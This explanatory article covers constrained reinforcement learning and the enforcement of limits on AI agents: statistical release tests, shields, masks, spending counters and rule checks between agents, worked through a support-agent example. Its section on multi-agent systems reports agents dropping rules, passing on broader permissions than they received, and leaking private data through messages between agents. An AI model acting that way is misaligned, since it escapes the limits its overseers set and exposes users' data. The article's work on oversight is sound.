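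Achiam next developed the PID multiplier with Stooke and Abbeel. Other researchers kept the trust region but replaced the recovery step with a projection onto the nearest policy that meets the estimated limit, so their method still depends on the estimate. Multipliers haven't proved dependable either, since both the ordinary and PID kinds broke some limits in the *CSPO* comparison. An operator who needs to know whether a particular version of the agent complies therefore has to measure that version.

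### Algorithms that can return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make that measurement part of the algorithm. The user defines a function g that is positive when a solution breaks the limit, and chooses an error allowance δ. The designer must then supply an algorithm a for which

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the randomly drawn data and a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns. Algorithms with this property are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. An earlier line of work on digital marketing, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes, guaranteed only that a new policy would probably earn more than the old one. The Seldonian framework lets users limit other things, such as harm.

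The usual design splits the data in two. The algorithm trains a candidate on one part and uses the other to compute an upper confidence bound on g. It returns the candidate if the bound is zero or below, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe in the theory. For a live agent, that normally means keeping the old version, which is safe only if the old version still meets the limit. If the slow path's price has risen to $0.12, rejecting every candidate leaves the agent spending $0.0575 per request. The operator therefore needs a fallback that stays well within the limit, such as sending all requests down the fast path.

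With δ at 5%, a candidate that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, but more than 5% of the released versions may break it. Suppose training produces 100 candidates, of which 80 are slightly over the limit and 20 are comfortably under it. If 4 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 pass, a fifth of the released versions are over the limit. Better training would lower that share by producing a smaller proportion of candidates over the limit.

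*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a model someone else trained. An operator could still run the held-out test on a vendor's model, but only to accept or reject it. Conformal methods, such as the one for routing between a cheap and an expensive model, instead adjust a threshold until the error rate is acceptable.

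### A held-out safety test for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues apply the design to Safe RLHF. During training they require

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit on the cost model's score. The added term makes the limit deliberately pessimistic. Training tries many versions against the same data, so the one it settles on tends to look safer there than it is, and a candidate trained right up to the limit would often fail the later test. K depends on the batch size, the size of the test set and the chosen confidence. The finished model then answers held-out prompts, and it passes if the upper bound from a Student's t-test, a standard method for averages, is within the limit.

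One experiment tested the guarantee on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an error allowance of 10%. The algorithm returned no unsafe models in 30 trials, which puts the failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence and so narrowly supports the 10% claim. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. Another experiment compared the algorithm with ordinary Safe RLHF at five increasingly strict limits, with only one run at each. Safe RLHF broke the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five.

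The pessimistic limit didn't make the model less helpful in a comparison with a model trained using Safe RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two models' replies to 100 new prompts. It judged the replies of the model with the pessimistic limit more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time, and more harmless 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time.

Their proof assumes that the average of the test scores follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for a few thousand graded scores but dangerous for rare events. If the support agent's operator scores each request 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and finds no harm in 100 test requests, the standard deviation is zero. The t-test's upper bound is then also zero, and the agent passes however strict the limit is. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It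 is safe, but certifying a harm rate of 0.2% would take about 374,000 requests with no harm, far more than an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs.

### How many episodes a rare harm requires

An agent with a true harm rate of 0.2% has a probability of 0.998ⁿ of handling n independent requests without harm. This probability falls to 5% at n = 1,497, so about 1,500 requests without harm are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%. But a good agent will usually fail this test. The support agent, with a true rate of 0.175%, has only about a 7% chance of passing, barely better than the 5% chance for an agent exactly at the limit.

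A larger test can allow some harmful actions. The table shows about how many requests the test needs for an agent to pass 80% of the time, while an agent at the limit passes only 5% of the time.

| True harm rate | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3,900 |
| 0.1% (all fast) | 10,000 |
| 0.15% | 45,000 |
| 0.175% (37.5% slow) | 189,000 |
| 0.2% | No number is enough |

In the test of 189,000 requests, the agent can take up to about 345 harmful actions and still pass. It would be expected to take 331, while an agent at the limit would be expected to take 378. If a person needs one minute to judge each request, labelling them all would take 3,150 hours. A classifier would be faster, but the test would then certify the rate at which the classifier flags harm, which has the problems described in the previous section.

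The best feasible mix costs exactly the $0.05 limit on average, so it would pass a cost test only 5% of the time, however long the test. Reducing the slow share to 35% lowers the average cost to $0.048, and the agent then passes a test of about 2,250 requests 80% of the time. The success rate falls from 77.5% to 77%. The harm rate also falls, to 0.17%, which cuts the harm test from 189,000 requests to about 130,000. An operator who plans to certify that an agent meets its limits should therefore train it to slightly stricter ones.

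### Testing several limits and several candidates

If an operator tests cost, latency and harm separately, each at a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong certificate can be as high as 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the three tests, so each gets 1.67%. The number of clean requests required to pass the harm test then rises from about 1,500 to 2,050.

A gate that releases a version only if it passes all three tests doesn't need this correction. A version that breaks the harm limit can be released only if it passes the harm test by luck, and the other two tests can only make its release less likely. The correction matters when somebody relies on a single certificate, for example by telling customers that the harm limit holds. However, requiring a version to pass all three tests means rejecting more good versions. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing each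 test and the tests are independent, it passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take more data, because each test would have to pass a good version about 93% of the time.

An operator who tests several candidates and releases whichever one passes always needs to correct for the number of tests. If an optimizer submits 20 candidates, all exactly at the harm limit, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is about 64%. Dividing the 5% by 20 restores the guarantee but raises the number of clean requests needed to pass to about 3,000. It usually takes fewer test requests to choose one candidate using other data and test only that one, which is the purpose of the Seldonian split.

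Editing a rejected candidate until it passes the same held-out cases has the same effect as submitting many candidates. The developer learns something about those cases from each rejection, so the cases gradually become training data even if the agent never sees them directly.

### A new version every few hours

Cursor's five-hour training cycle would allow 1,752 versions a year. If all of them were slightly over a limit, a 5% test could let through about 88. To keep the chance of any wrong release during the year to 5%, the operator would have to divide each test's 5% error allowance by 1,752. The clean-request test would grow only to about 5,200 requests, but an agent with any realistic harm rate would almost never pass it. An agent with a harm rate of 0.175% would need around 740,000 requests per version to pass four times in five, or 41 requests per second to finish within five hours.

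If the agent has no planned end date, the operator can give each new version a smaller share of the allowance than the last. For example, version k could get 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which adds up to 5% over an unlimited number of versions. The clean-request test would then need about 1,840 requests for the first version, 6,100 for the hundredth and 8,400 for the thousandth. That number rises slowly with each version, which gives the operator a reason not to use the allowance on trivial updates. An operator who releases monthly and tests thoroughly may get more useful certificates than one who tests every few hours.

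Repeating a test creates a similar error. If a team recalculates a 5% test each day and releases the version as soon as it passes, an agent exactly at the limit will eventually pass. A sequential test avoids this. For a 0.2% limit, the program can start a score at 1, multiply it by 0.999/0.998 after each harmless request and halve it after each harmful one. The operator releases the version when the score reaches 20. For an agent at or above the limit, the score never rises on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it. The score reaches 20 after about 3,000 harmless requests, plus roughly 690 more for each harmful action. This score suits an agent with a true rate near 0.1%. An agent at 0.175% would rarely reach 20, because each harmful action lowers the score by more than the harmless requests in between raise it on average.

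### Logs from the old version

Live logs are plentiful, but they record what the old version did. Suppose the old support agent sent 10% of requests down the slow path and the new one will send 37.5%. The average cost in the logs is $0.028 per request, so the new version would easily pass a cost test based on them, even though its own average would be $0.05.

Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to actions that the new version would take more often. Each slow request in the logs counts 3.75 times (37.5/10), and each fast one about 0.69 times (62.5/90). The weighted average cost is $0.05, the correct value. However, the estimated harm rate is noisier because it depends heavily on a small number of slow requests. For the same precision, the operator needs about 2.7 times as many logged requests as if the new version had handled them.

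The noise grows quickly when an agent makes several decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. If each of ten decisions differed as much as this one, 10,000 logged episodes would give about as much information as 22 episodes from the new version. The method also fails if the new version does something the old one never did. An update that rewrites the replies on the slow path can therefore make the old logs useless for measuring harm, even if the routing stays the same.

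Chittepu and colleagues run the new version on old prompts, which avoids the need for the weights. They warn that their guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same after release, and that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. Testing a support agent this way has a further problem in longer conversations, because the customer's second message in the log is a reply to the old version's first answer, not the new version's.

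The most realistic test uses requests from live customers, but it exposes them to any harmful actions the new version takes. If it took harmful actions on 0.175% of requests, a test of 189,000 requests would involve about 331 of them. Testing in a simulator would avoid harming customers, but the certificate would then apply only to simulated customers.

### The release gate in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's November 2026 guide to Foundry requires every candidate to pass all critical safety and business checks before release, as well as meet the quality, cost and latency limits that go with the guide's two objectives. An update meant to raise quality must reach a target gain on the kinds of task that were failing and preserve scores elsewhere, while one meant to cut cost may change quality only within an allowed margin.

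The company using the platform builds much of the release check. Its team writes the release policy script, prepares a test harness with sandboxed tools, reviews which outcomes count as correct, and sets up the routing for a canary release, which sends a small share of live sessions to the new version. The strength of any guarantee therefore depends on that team's work. A script that compares measured averages with the limits is a sensible regression test, but it doesn't guarantee that live rates will stay within those limits.

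| The gate checks | A pass doesn't certify |
|---|---|
| Quality floor and scores by category | The success rate on next month's requests |
| Critical safety checks | A harm rate lower than the number of cases can support |
| Average cost in the tests | Average cost on the live mix of requests |
| Latency in the tests | Delays from live tools or a busy server |

The number of cases matters most when checking for harm. If a candidate passes all 500 cases in a suite without a harmful action, the team can be 95% confident that its harm rate is below about 0.6%, which is three times the support agent's limit. Even this bound assumes that the cases are a random sample of the traffic. Foundry's sampling tool filters out repetitive messages and selects diverse conversations, which helps find faults but makes rare requests more common in the dataset than in the live service. Average cost and harm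 will therefore differ between the two. To estimate live cost or harm, the team would need a separate random sample or weights that restore the live mix.

A canary release tests the new version on the right mix of requests, but it is slow. If the system receives 10,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, collecting 1,500 clean requests takes three days. The 189,000-request test would take more than a year.

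The optimizer that proposes and ranks the changes was still in preview in November, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), and Microsoft offers it without a service-level agreement (*Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)*, 2026). Its ranking shouldn't count as the safety test, because it selects the top candidate using the optimizer's own data, where scores can be much higher than on independent tests. In *RECAP*, Deshpande, Chawla and colleagues (2026) tested other prompt optimizers on changing instructions, such as word limits and required phrases. Three of the methods reported high pass rates on examples they had generated themselves, but did no better on the real tests than a model that was simply given the current instructions. With one large model, the three met between 45% and 57% of the instructions, compared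 with 63% without an optimizer.

Deshpande and colleagues also warn that a stable average can hide a decline on a single requirement, which supports Microsoft's rule that every critical check must pass. In *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026), Microsoft advises teams to freeze the version before testing and release exactly that version. If the support team corrects one line of the prompt after the test, the certificate no longer covers the agent that customers will use.

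## Enforcing limits while the agent runs

A multiplier changes how often an agent takes an unwanted action, and a release test estimates that frequency, but neither blocks an individual action. Suppose the support agent must never delete a customer's account. If the operator gives each deletion a cost of 1 and limits the average cost to 0.001 per request, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day can delete ten accounts a day and still meet the limit. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to constrained decision processes in general, that a limit on expected cost still permits rare catastrophic failures.

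A limit of exactly zero would in theory forbid deletion, because a cost that is never negative averages zero only if the agent never incurs it. Training can't achieve this with a typical policy network, which gives every available action some probability, and 1,500 test requests without a deletion show only that the rate is below about 0.2%. Ruling out an action requires a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out.

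Such a check is much stricter than a limit of the same size on the average. If no request may cost more than $0.05, the support agent can never use the slow path, which costs $0.10. It then resolves 70% of requests at $0.02 each, compared with 77.5% when the $0.05 limit applies to the average. Raising the cap to $0.10 would allow the slow path again, but the agent could then use it for every request. To control both the monthly bill and the cost of any single request, an operator therefore needs two limits: a cap of, say, $0.15 that a program enforces on each request, and an average of $0.05 that a multiplier or a running balance maintains.

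### Masks and shields

The simplest check is an action mask, which removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a mask that takes the current state and a yes-or-no safety verdict on each action, sets the probability of every blocked action to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If a router gives 50% to the fast path, 30% to the slow path and 20% to a handover to staff, blocking the slow path leaves 71.4% for the fast path and 28.6% for the handover. The safety guarantee holds if the verdicts never allow an unsafe action and at least one action always remains. Wrongly blocking safe actions doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can make the agent less successful at its task.

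For a language-model agent, a mask can be as simple as leaving the deletion tool off its list of tools. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, recommends putting hard constraints in software and limiting agents' actions more than their reasoning. Lyft, for example, sends support cases involving fraud or safety to people but doesn't script every step its agents take. Lorica cautions that most published results on such deployments come from vendors or the companies using the agents.

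A fixed list fails when an action is harmless now but makes a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield that plans ahead. The inputs are a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always hold, and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. From these, the program builds the shield in three steps:

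1. It turns the rule and the model into a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses how to act.
2. It finds every state from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
3. In each state, it permits only the actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

One example is a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds could add six litres. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

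The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, even while the policy is changing, which makes shields attractive for an agent that keeps learning after deployment. But it depends on an accurate model of the environment. If the inflow rose to three litres per second, the valve could open at 93 litres and the tank would overflow, even with the shield working as designed.

Shields can also speed up learning. In a driving test, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a grid world with an adversary, where the shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

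When no action is perfectly safe, a shield can block the actions that are too risky. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the probability that each action leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. In a two-player version of the game Snake, the shield could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

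A support agent's shield can track order totals and account states, but nobody can list everything a customer might write. To block harmful replies, the operator would need a classifier, and the shield's guarantee would be limited by the classifier's detection rate. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful actions would cut the agent's harm rate from 0.175% to 0.035%. Like the cost models in Safe RLHF, though, it may catch fewer as the agent changes.

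### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

Many actions are quantities, such as a steering angle or the size of a refund. Projection takes the proposed action u and returns the closest permitted one, by solving

minimise ‖ũ − u‖² over ũ, subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0,

where x is the state and s describes the safety limits. If the support agent may refund up to $50 and proposes $80, the program pays $50. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, assume that the permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, so that the closest action is unique. A rule that allows a refund of either $0 or $80 breaks this assumption, because a proposal of $40 is equally close to both. The permitted set must also contain at least one action and rest on a correct model of what actions do.

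Robots often use a version called a control barrier, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger. If h is the remaining distance to the safety margin, h may shrink no faster than αh per second. With α at 2, a robot half a metre from the margin may approach at up to one metre per second, and the permitted speed falls to zero as the robot reaches the margin.

The safe action closest to the agent's proposal isn't always sensible. A $50 refund on a faulty $80 item may satisfy nobody, and handing the case to staff would be better. Krasowski and colleagues call this alternative "action replacement", in which the program swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that need not resemble it. In their tests on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, masking, projection and replacement all kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

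### Spending counters and deadlines

A spending counter allows a call only if the amount spent so far plus the call's highest possible price is within the budget. Spending then can't exceed the budget, provided that the price is a true maximum and every call goes through the counter. The price of a model call depends on the length of the reply, so the program has to cap that length in advance. It also has to reserve that maximum price before the call starts. Otherwise, two $0.10 calls made at the same moment could both pass with only $0.15 left.

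A counter that checks only the next call can still let the agent run out of budget before the session ends. Suppose a session has four requests and a budget of $0.20, and the router prefers the slow path. The counter permits two slow answers, which use up the budget, and the last two customers get no answer. The agent resolves 1.8 requests on average. If the counter also reserves $0.02 for each request still to come, it blocks the second slow answer, and the agent resolves 3.0 on average. Like the water-tank shield, the counter with a reserve permits only actions that leave a safe way to continue.

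The program enforces a deadline the same way, but it also needs a fallback. It takes the elapsed time and the time the fallback needs, and returns either the finished answer or the fallback. If every customer must have a reply within 10 seconds and the fallback is the fast path, which takes 3, the program must stop the slow path after 7. In the running example the slow path always takes 20 seconds, so starting it would waste money. If 60% of slow answers instead finished within 7 seconds, with the usual success rates, the agent would resolve 82% of requests, all within the deadline, at a cost of up to about $0.11 per request.

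This guarantee assumes that the fallback finishes within its 3 seconds, even on a busy server, and that stopping the slow path leaves nothing half done. If the slow path has issued a refund but not yet recorded it, the fallback may issue a second one.

*Latency-aware Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Semantic Communications* (Li, Lin and Aijaz, 2026) combines multipliers with a deadline shield in a simulated mobile network. The controller chooses how thoroughly to update the models that decode each user's data, from full retraining to no update. Users have deadlines of 6 to 12 milliseconds, and full retraining typically takes 8.4 milliseconds. Multipliers keep average processing time and lateness within limits. If a proposed update would miss a deadline, the shield first drops some users from it, then tries a lighter update, and makes no update if necessary. The controller met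 its deadlines in all 30 evaluation episodes. Of the variants Li, Lin and Aijaz tested, the one without the shield earned the lowest reward, but they don't report how many deadlines it missed.

### What the learner should learn from a correction

In theory, enforcing a limit doesn't have to hold back learning. Oh and colleagues treat the safety filter, their term for a component that overrides unsafe actions, as part of the environment. They prove that a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the limit, provided it runs with the same filter. The proof assumes fixed dynamics and rewards, a safe starting state, and a perfect filter that steps in only when an action would make safety impossible to maintain. The hard limit itself can still reduce performance, as the $0.05 cap on each request does.

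One experiment tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and no violations occurred in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

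In practice, much depends on which action the training program records. Suppose the agent proposes a $500 refund, the filter pays $50, and the customer is satisfied, which earns 1 point. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

| Training record | Effect in the refund example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action, actual reward | $500 earns 1 point |
| Proposed action, reward minus a penalty | $500 earns less than 1 point |
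| Corrected action, actual reward | $50 earns 1 point |
| Corrected action and penalised proposal | $50 earns 1 point, and $500 earns less |

The first option teaches the agent that proposing $500 works. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the network that estimates how good each action is, on the executed action. This suits algorithms that can learn from any recorded behaviour, but works less well for on-policy algorithms, which are designed to learn from actions the current policy chose.

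Projection adds a difficulty that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Proposals of $80 and $500 both become $50 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that $80 was closer to the limit. If the projection is built into the policy network, changing a $500 proposal by a dollar doesn't change the refund, so the training signal for the refund's size is zero. Their experiments confirmed that aliasing does more damage in this second design, although suitable remedies made the two designs competitive. A common remedy is to penalize the agent in proportion to how far projection moves its proposal.

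The evidence on penalties is mixed. They improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' tests, but in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent to find the best route received no penalty and gave the shield a ranked list of three actions to choose from.

### Policies that rely on their shield

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to act safely without it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested this by training agents to play Snake with a reward that encouraged risky attacks, then having each agent play 1,000 games with and without the shield.

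| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, how the players had trained made little difference. With the shield off, the player that had trained without it did best, because it had learned from collisions to avoid them. A support agent can't learn that way without harming customers.

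The effect can be far larger. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross a shared space with a collision filter, then removed the filter. They wanted to avoid running it because coordinating the whole team took 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy. The table shows the share of test episodes with a collision. All the policies were trained with three robots.

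| Training behind the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, proposed actions | 98.3% | 100% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Standard algorithm plus distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Executed actions plus distillation | 0% | 7% |

Learning from executed actions removed most of the collisions among three robots but didn't help in a crowd, because the filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data. Distillation filled that gap by generating artificial near-collision states, computing the filter's action in each, and training the policy to imitate those actions. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of collision, but it assumes simple robot dynamics and artificial states that cover the situations the robots will meet.

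An agent trained with a filter doesn't necessarily come to rely on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and less as training went on. This decline is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the car would drive without the filter.

An operator who doesn't need to remove the shield should keep it, and should test and release the shield and policy as one system. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes this approach with robots. Each policy learns to work with its filter and keeps that filter after training. If the shield fails, the agent should stop.

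A filter that learns from data can also forget dangerous examples as the policy becomes safer and produces fewer of them. To avoid this, *FAITH* (2026) keeps old unsafe and nearly unsafe examples in the filter's training data.

### Dead ends

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action available, as long as the environment behaves as modelled. Other methods need a fallback for states in which no action passes the check. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* takes the least dangerous action, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a default policy. With Gadipudi and colleagues' filter, a robot may already be coasting towards an obstacle with too much momentum for any available acceleration to satisfy the safety rule. The filter then permits a violation with a penalty, so the hard limit becomes a soft one in the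 most dangerous states.

For a support agent, a better default is to hand the request to staff. The operator has to make sure this option always exists, including at night, when the agent may only be able to queue the request and tell the customer to expect a delay.

A shield that blocks too much is also hard to correct. The agent never tries the blocked actions, so its logs contain no evidence that they were safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that updates from new data, but the method has to balance safety against the exploration needed to find safe actions it has blocked.

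### Limits lost between agents

All these checks work only if the limit reaches the program that enforces it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, argue that systems of several language-model agents often lose the limit on the way, which they call constraint drift. An agent may drop a rule when it summarises a conversation, or pass on broader permissions than it received. In one of their examples, an instruction not to delete files outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files".

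The same thing could happen to a budget. Suppose the support agent has $0.05 for a request and asks a second agent to find the refund rule, without mentioning the budget. The support agent spends $0.02 and the second agent spends $0.10. If the operator's logs list the $0.10 under a different task, the training data shows a request that cost only $0.02, so the training program lowers the cost multiplier instead of correcting the overspending.

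They propose storing each rule as a signed record outside the agents' conversation. The record holds a fingerprint of the rule's text, a test that software can run, the rule's scope and priority, an expiry date and a version number. A shared state lists the active rules, each agent's permissions, the remaining budgets, labels on sensitive data and withdrawn permissions. Before a critical action, a program checks that the agent is using the current state, is allowed to take the action, and won't send sensitive data anywhere it isn't allowed to go. The program also runs the test for every active rule, then permits or blocks the action and records the decision in a log in which any alteration can be detected.

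Every executed action complies with the rules in force if every critical action goes through this check, nobody can forge a signature, and the program correctly predicts what each action will do. The last condition is hard to meet because a shell command, for example, can have effects that no checker foresees. The paper recommends sandboxing or human review when the effects are uncertain.

Li and colleagues tested part of the design on 4,979 recorded traces from multi-agent systems in healthcare, finance, law and business. The table shows how many traces leaked private information through each channel.

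| Check | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

Checking only the final answer made the system look safe from outside but left almost all the leaks in place. This is good evidence for checking internal messages too. But the test replayed old traces, so it can't show whether agents would still finish their work without the redacted information or would find another way to pass it on.

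The rest of the design is a proposal. The replay didn't cover delegated permissions, live learning or spending budgets, so the budget example above remains untested. Li and colleagues suggest that training should compare usefulness only among runs that followed every mandatory rule, and use the other runs only as examples of violations. As a first step, they searched for a redaction policy on the recorded traces. The best one kept all the permitted information in the final answers and exposed forbidden information in 1.7% of held-out traces, within their 2% limit. In their design, learning may also lead to proposed changes to vague or overly strict rules, but these must pass through the same governance process as any other change before taking effect.

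## Keeping to limits when tasks and conditions change

Suppose the supplier of the support agent's slow path raises its price from $0.10 to $0.14 per request. The router still sends 37.5% of requests that way, so the average cost rises from $0.05 to $0.065. To stay within the $0.05 limit, the router can now send only 25% of requests to the slow path, and the agent would resolve 75% of all requests instead of 77.5%.

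A multiplier eventually brings the average back within the limit, but it can first move in the wrong direction. Suppose the router needs 20 updates to learn the new price, with 1,000 requests per update. It overspends by $15 per update, or $300 in total, and the multiplier, with a step size of 1, rises from 2.5 to 2.8. It needed to fall, because the slow path now gains 0.20 successes for an extra $0.12, which lowers the break-even weight to 1.67 points per dollar. Once the router knows the price, it sends every request down the fast path for about 38 updates, until the multiplier has fallen to 1.67. During that time it resolves 70% of requests, when it could have resolved 75%.

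Overspending is worse if the price falls before it rises. Suppose the slow path costs $0.04 for long enough that the multiplier drops to zero, and the price then rises to $0.14. Even a router that receives the new price immediately will use the slow path for everything until the multiplier climbs back to 1.67. That takes 19 updates and costs about $1,710 more than the limit allows.

### A router that follows prices

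*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested a router on this pattern. The router chose among three language models, the most expensive of which cost about 530 times as much as the cheapest. The most expensive model's price dropped almost to zero after 608 requests and returned to normal after another 608. The table shows average spending in each phase as a multiple of the limit, for the middle of three budgets.

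| Router | Normal price | Price cut | Price restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost weight, keeps all old data | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| The same, told of each price change | 0.57 | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| Fixed cost weight, discounts old data | 1.50 | 0.43 | 4.13 |
| Multiplier, discounts old data | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Even the router that was given each new price spent more than twice its limit at the end. The version with a multiplier exceeded the limit by at most about 4% at all three budgets. It updates the multiplier after every request, using a running average in which a request's weight halves every 14 requests, so it reacts far faster than a program that updates once per thousand requests.

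It also blocks any model whose price exceeds the highest price divided by 1 + λ, so the most expensive model is unavailable whenever the multiplier λ is above zero. The experiment removed this block and the multiplier together, so the block may account for much of the control over spending. The phase averages could also hide a burst of overspending just after the price went back up.

Taberner-Miller states that the standard theoretical guarantees don't cover this router, so the evidence for it comes from the simulation. In the simulation, the router received the exact cost and a quality score immediately after each request. In live service, reports of harm arrive much later than costs, so a multiplier that adjusts faster helps limit cost more than harm.

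In another test, prices stayed the same but the quality of the mid-priced model was lowered by about 18%. At the middle budget, the router cut that model's share from 71% to 50%. When the quality recovered, the share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests. Spending stayed within the limit throughout. The share recovered slowly because the router had discounted older evidence in order to adapt, which left it with little evidence of the model's earlier quality.

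### Old limits as constraints on new learning

An agent can also lose its earlier compliance with a limit. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define the problem so that both kinds of forgetting count as violations. The agent meets a series of tasks, where a new task can mean new dynamics, rewards, costs or limits. During task τ, it must

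maximise V_τ(π) over policies π, subject to

- V_κ(π) ≥ V_κ(π*_κ) − ε for every earlier task κ, and
- C_j,κ(π) ≤ d_j,κ for every limit j and every task κ so far, including the current one.

V_κ(π) is the expected reward of policy π on task κ, π*_κ is the best policy the agent had for that task, and ε is the loss of performance the operator will tolerate. C_j,κ is the expected cost, and d_j,κ is its limit.

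If the old and new prices count as two tasks, the support agent can't meet this definition with an ε of one point unless its router is given the current price. Without that information, the router must give slow answers to at most 25% of requests to stay within the limit at $0.14. At the old price, that share resolves 75% of requests, which is 2.5 percentage points below the earlier best. A router that is given the price can use 37.5% slow answers at the old price and 25% at the new one, which satisfies the definition. Giving the agent information about the changed condition may therefore help more than a better training algorithm.

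Coursey and colleagues assume that tasks change abruptly, that the agent knows when they change, and that the limits are soft ones that hold on average. In live traffic, a supplier's price rise fits the first two assumptions fairly well. A gradual shift towards angrier customers or more complicated orders fits neither, and an operator would first have to detect it. Because the limits hold only on average, the definition can't be used for actions the agent must never take.

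### Robots that lose their legs

Their experiments used three simulated robots and five random seeds per method. The two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant had to run as fast as possible below a speed limit. Every million steps, the program removed one or two legs or put them back. In Safe Continual World, a robot arm had to turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three tasks, without tipping a coffee mug in its way.

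Safe EWC is their own method. It builds on elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which estimates how much each of a network's weights mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. The added term in the training loss is

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ its value at the end of an earlier task, and Fᵢ its estimated importance. Here λ is a fixed setting, unlike a multiplier. To limit cost, Safe EWC subtracts a fixed penalty of 5 points per unit of cost from the reward.

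| Method | HalfCheetah cost | HalfCheetah forgetting | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 7,368.4 | 0.242 | 9,181.0 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 495.5 | 0.588 | 886.4 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 830.6 | 0.284 | 1,009.7 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PID multiplier | 576.5 | 0.242 | 800.6 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 393.1 | 0.180 | 312.4 | 14% | 25,014 |

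Forgetting is the drop in reward when a robot returns to a task, divided by the reward it had gained by learning that task. CPO, which predicts the cost of each policy change before making it, forgot the most on HalfCheetah. Forgetting was generally low on Ant because most methods were still improving near the end and often did better when they returned to a task.

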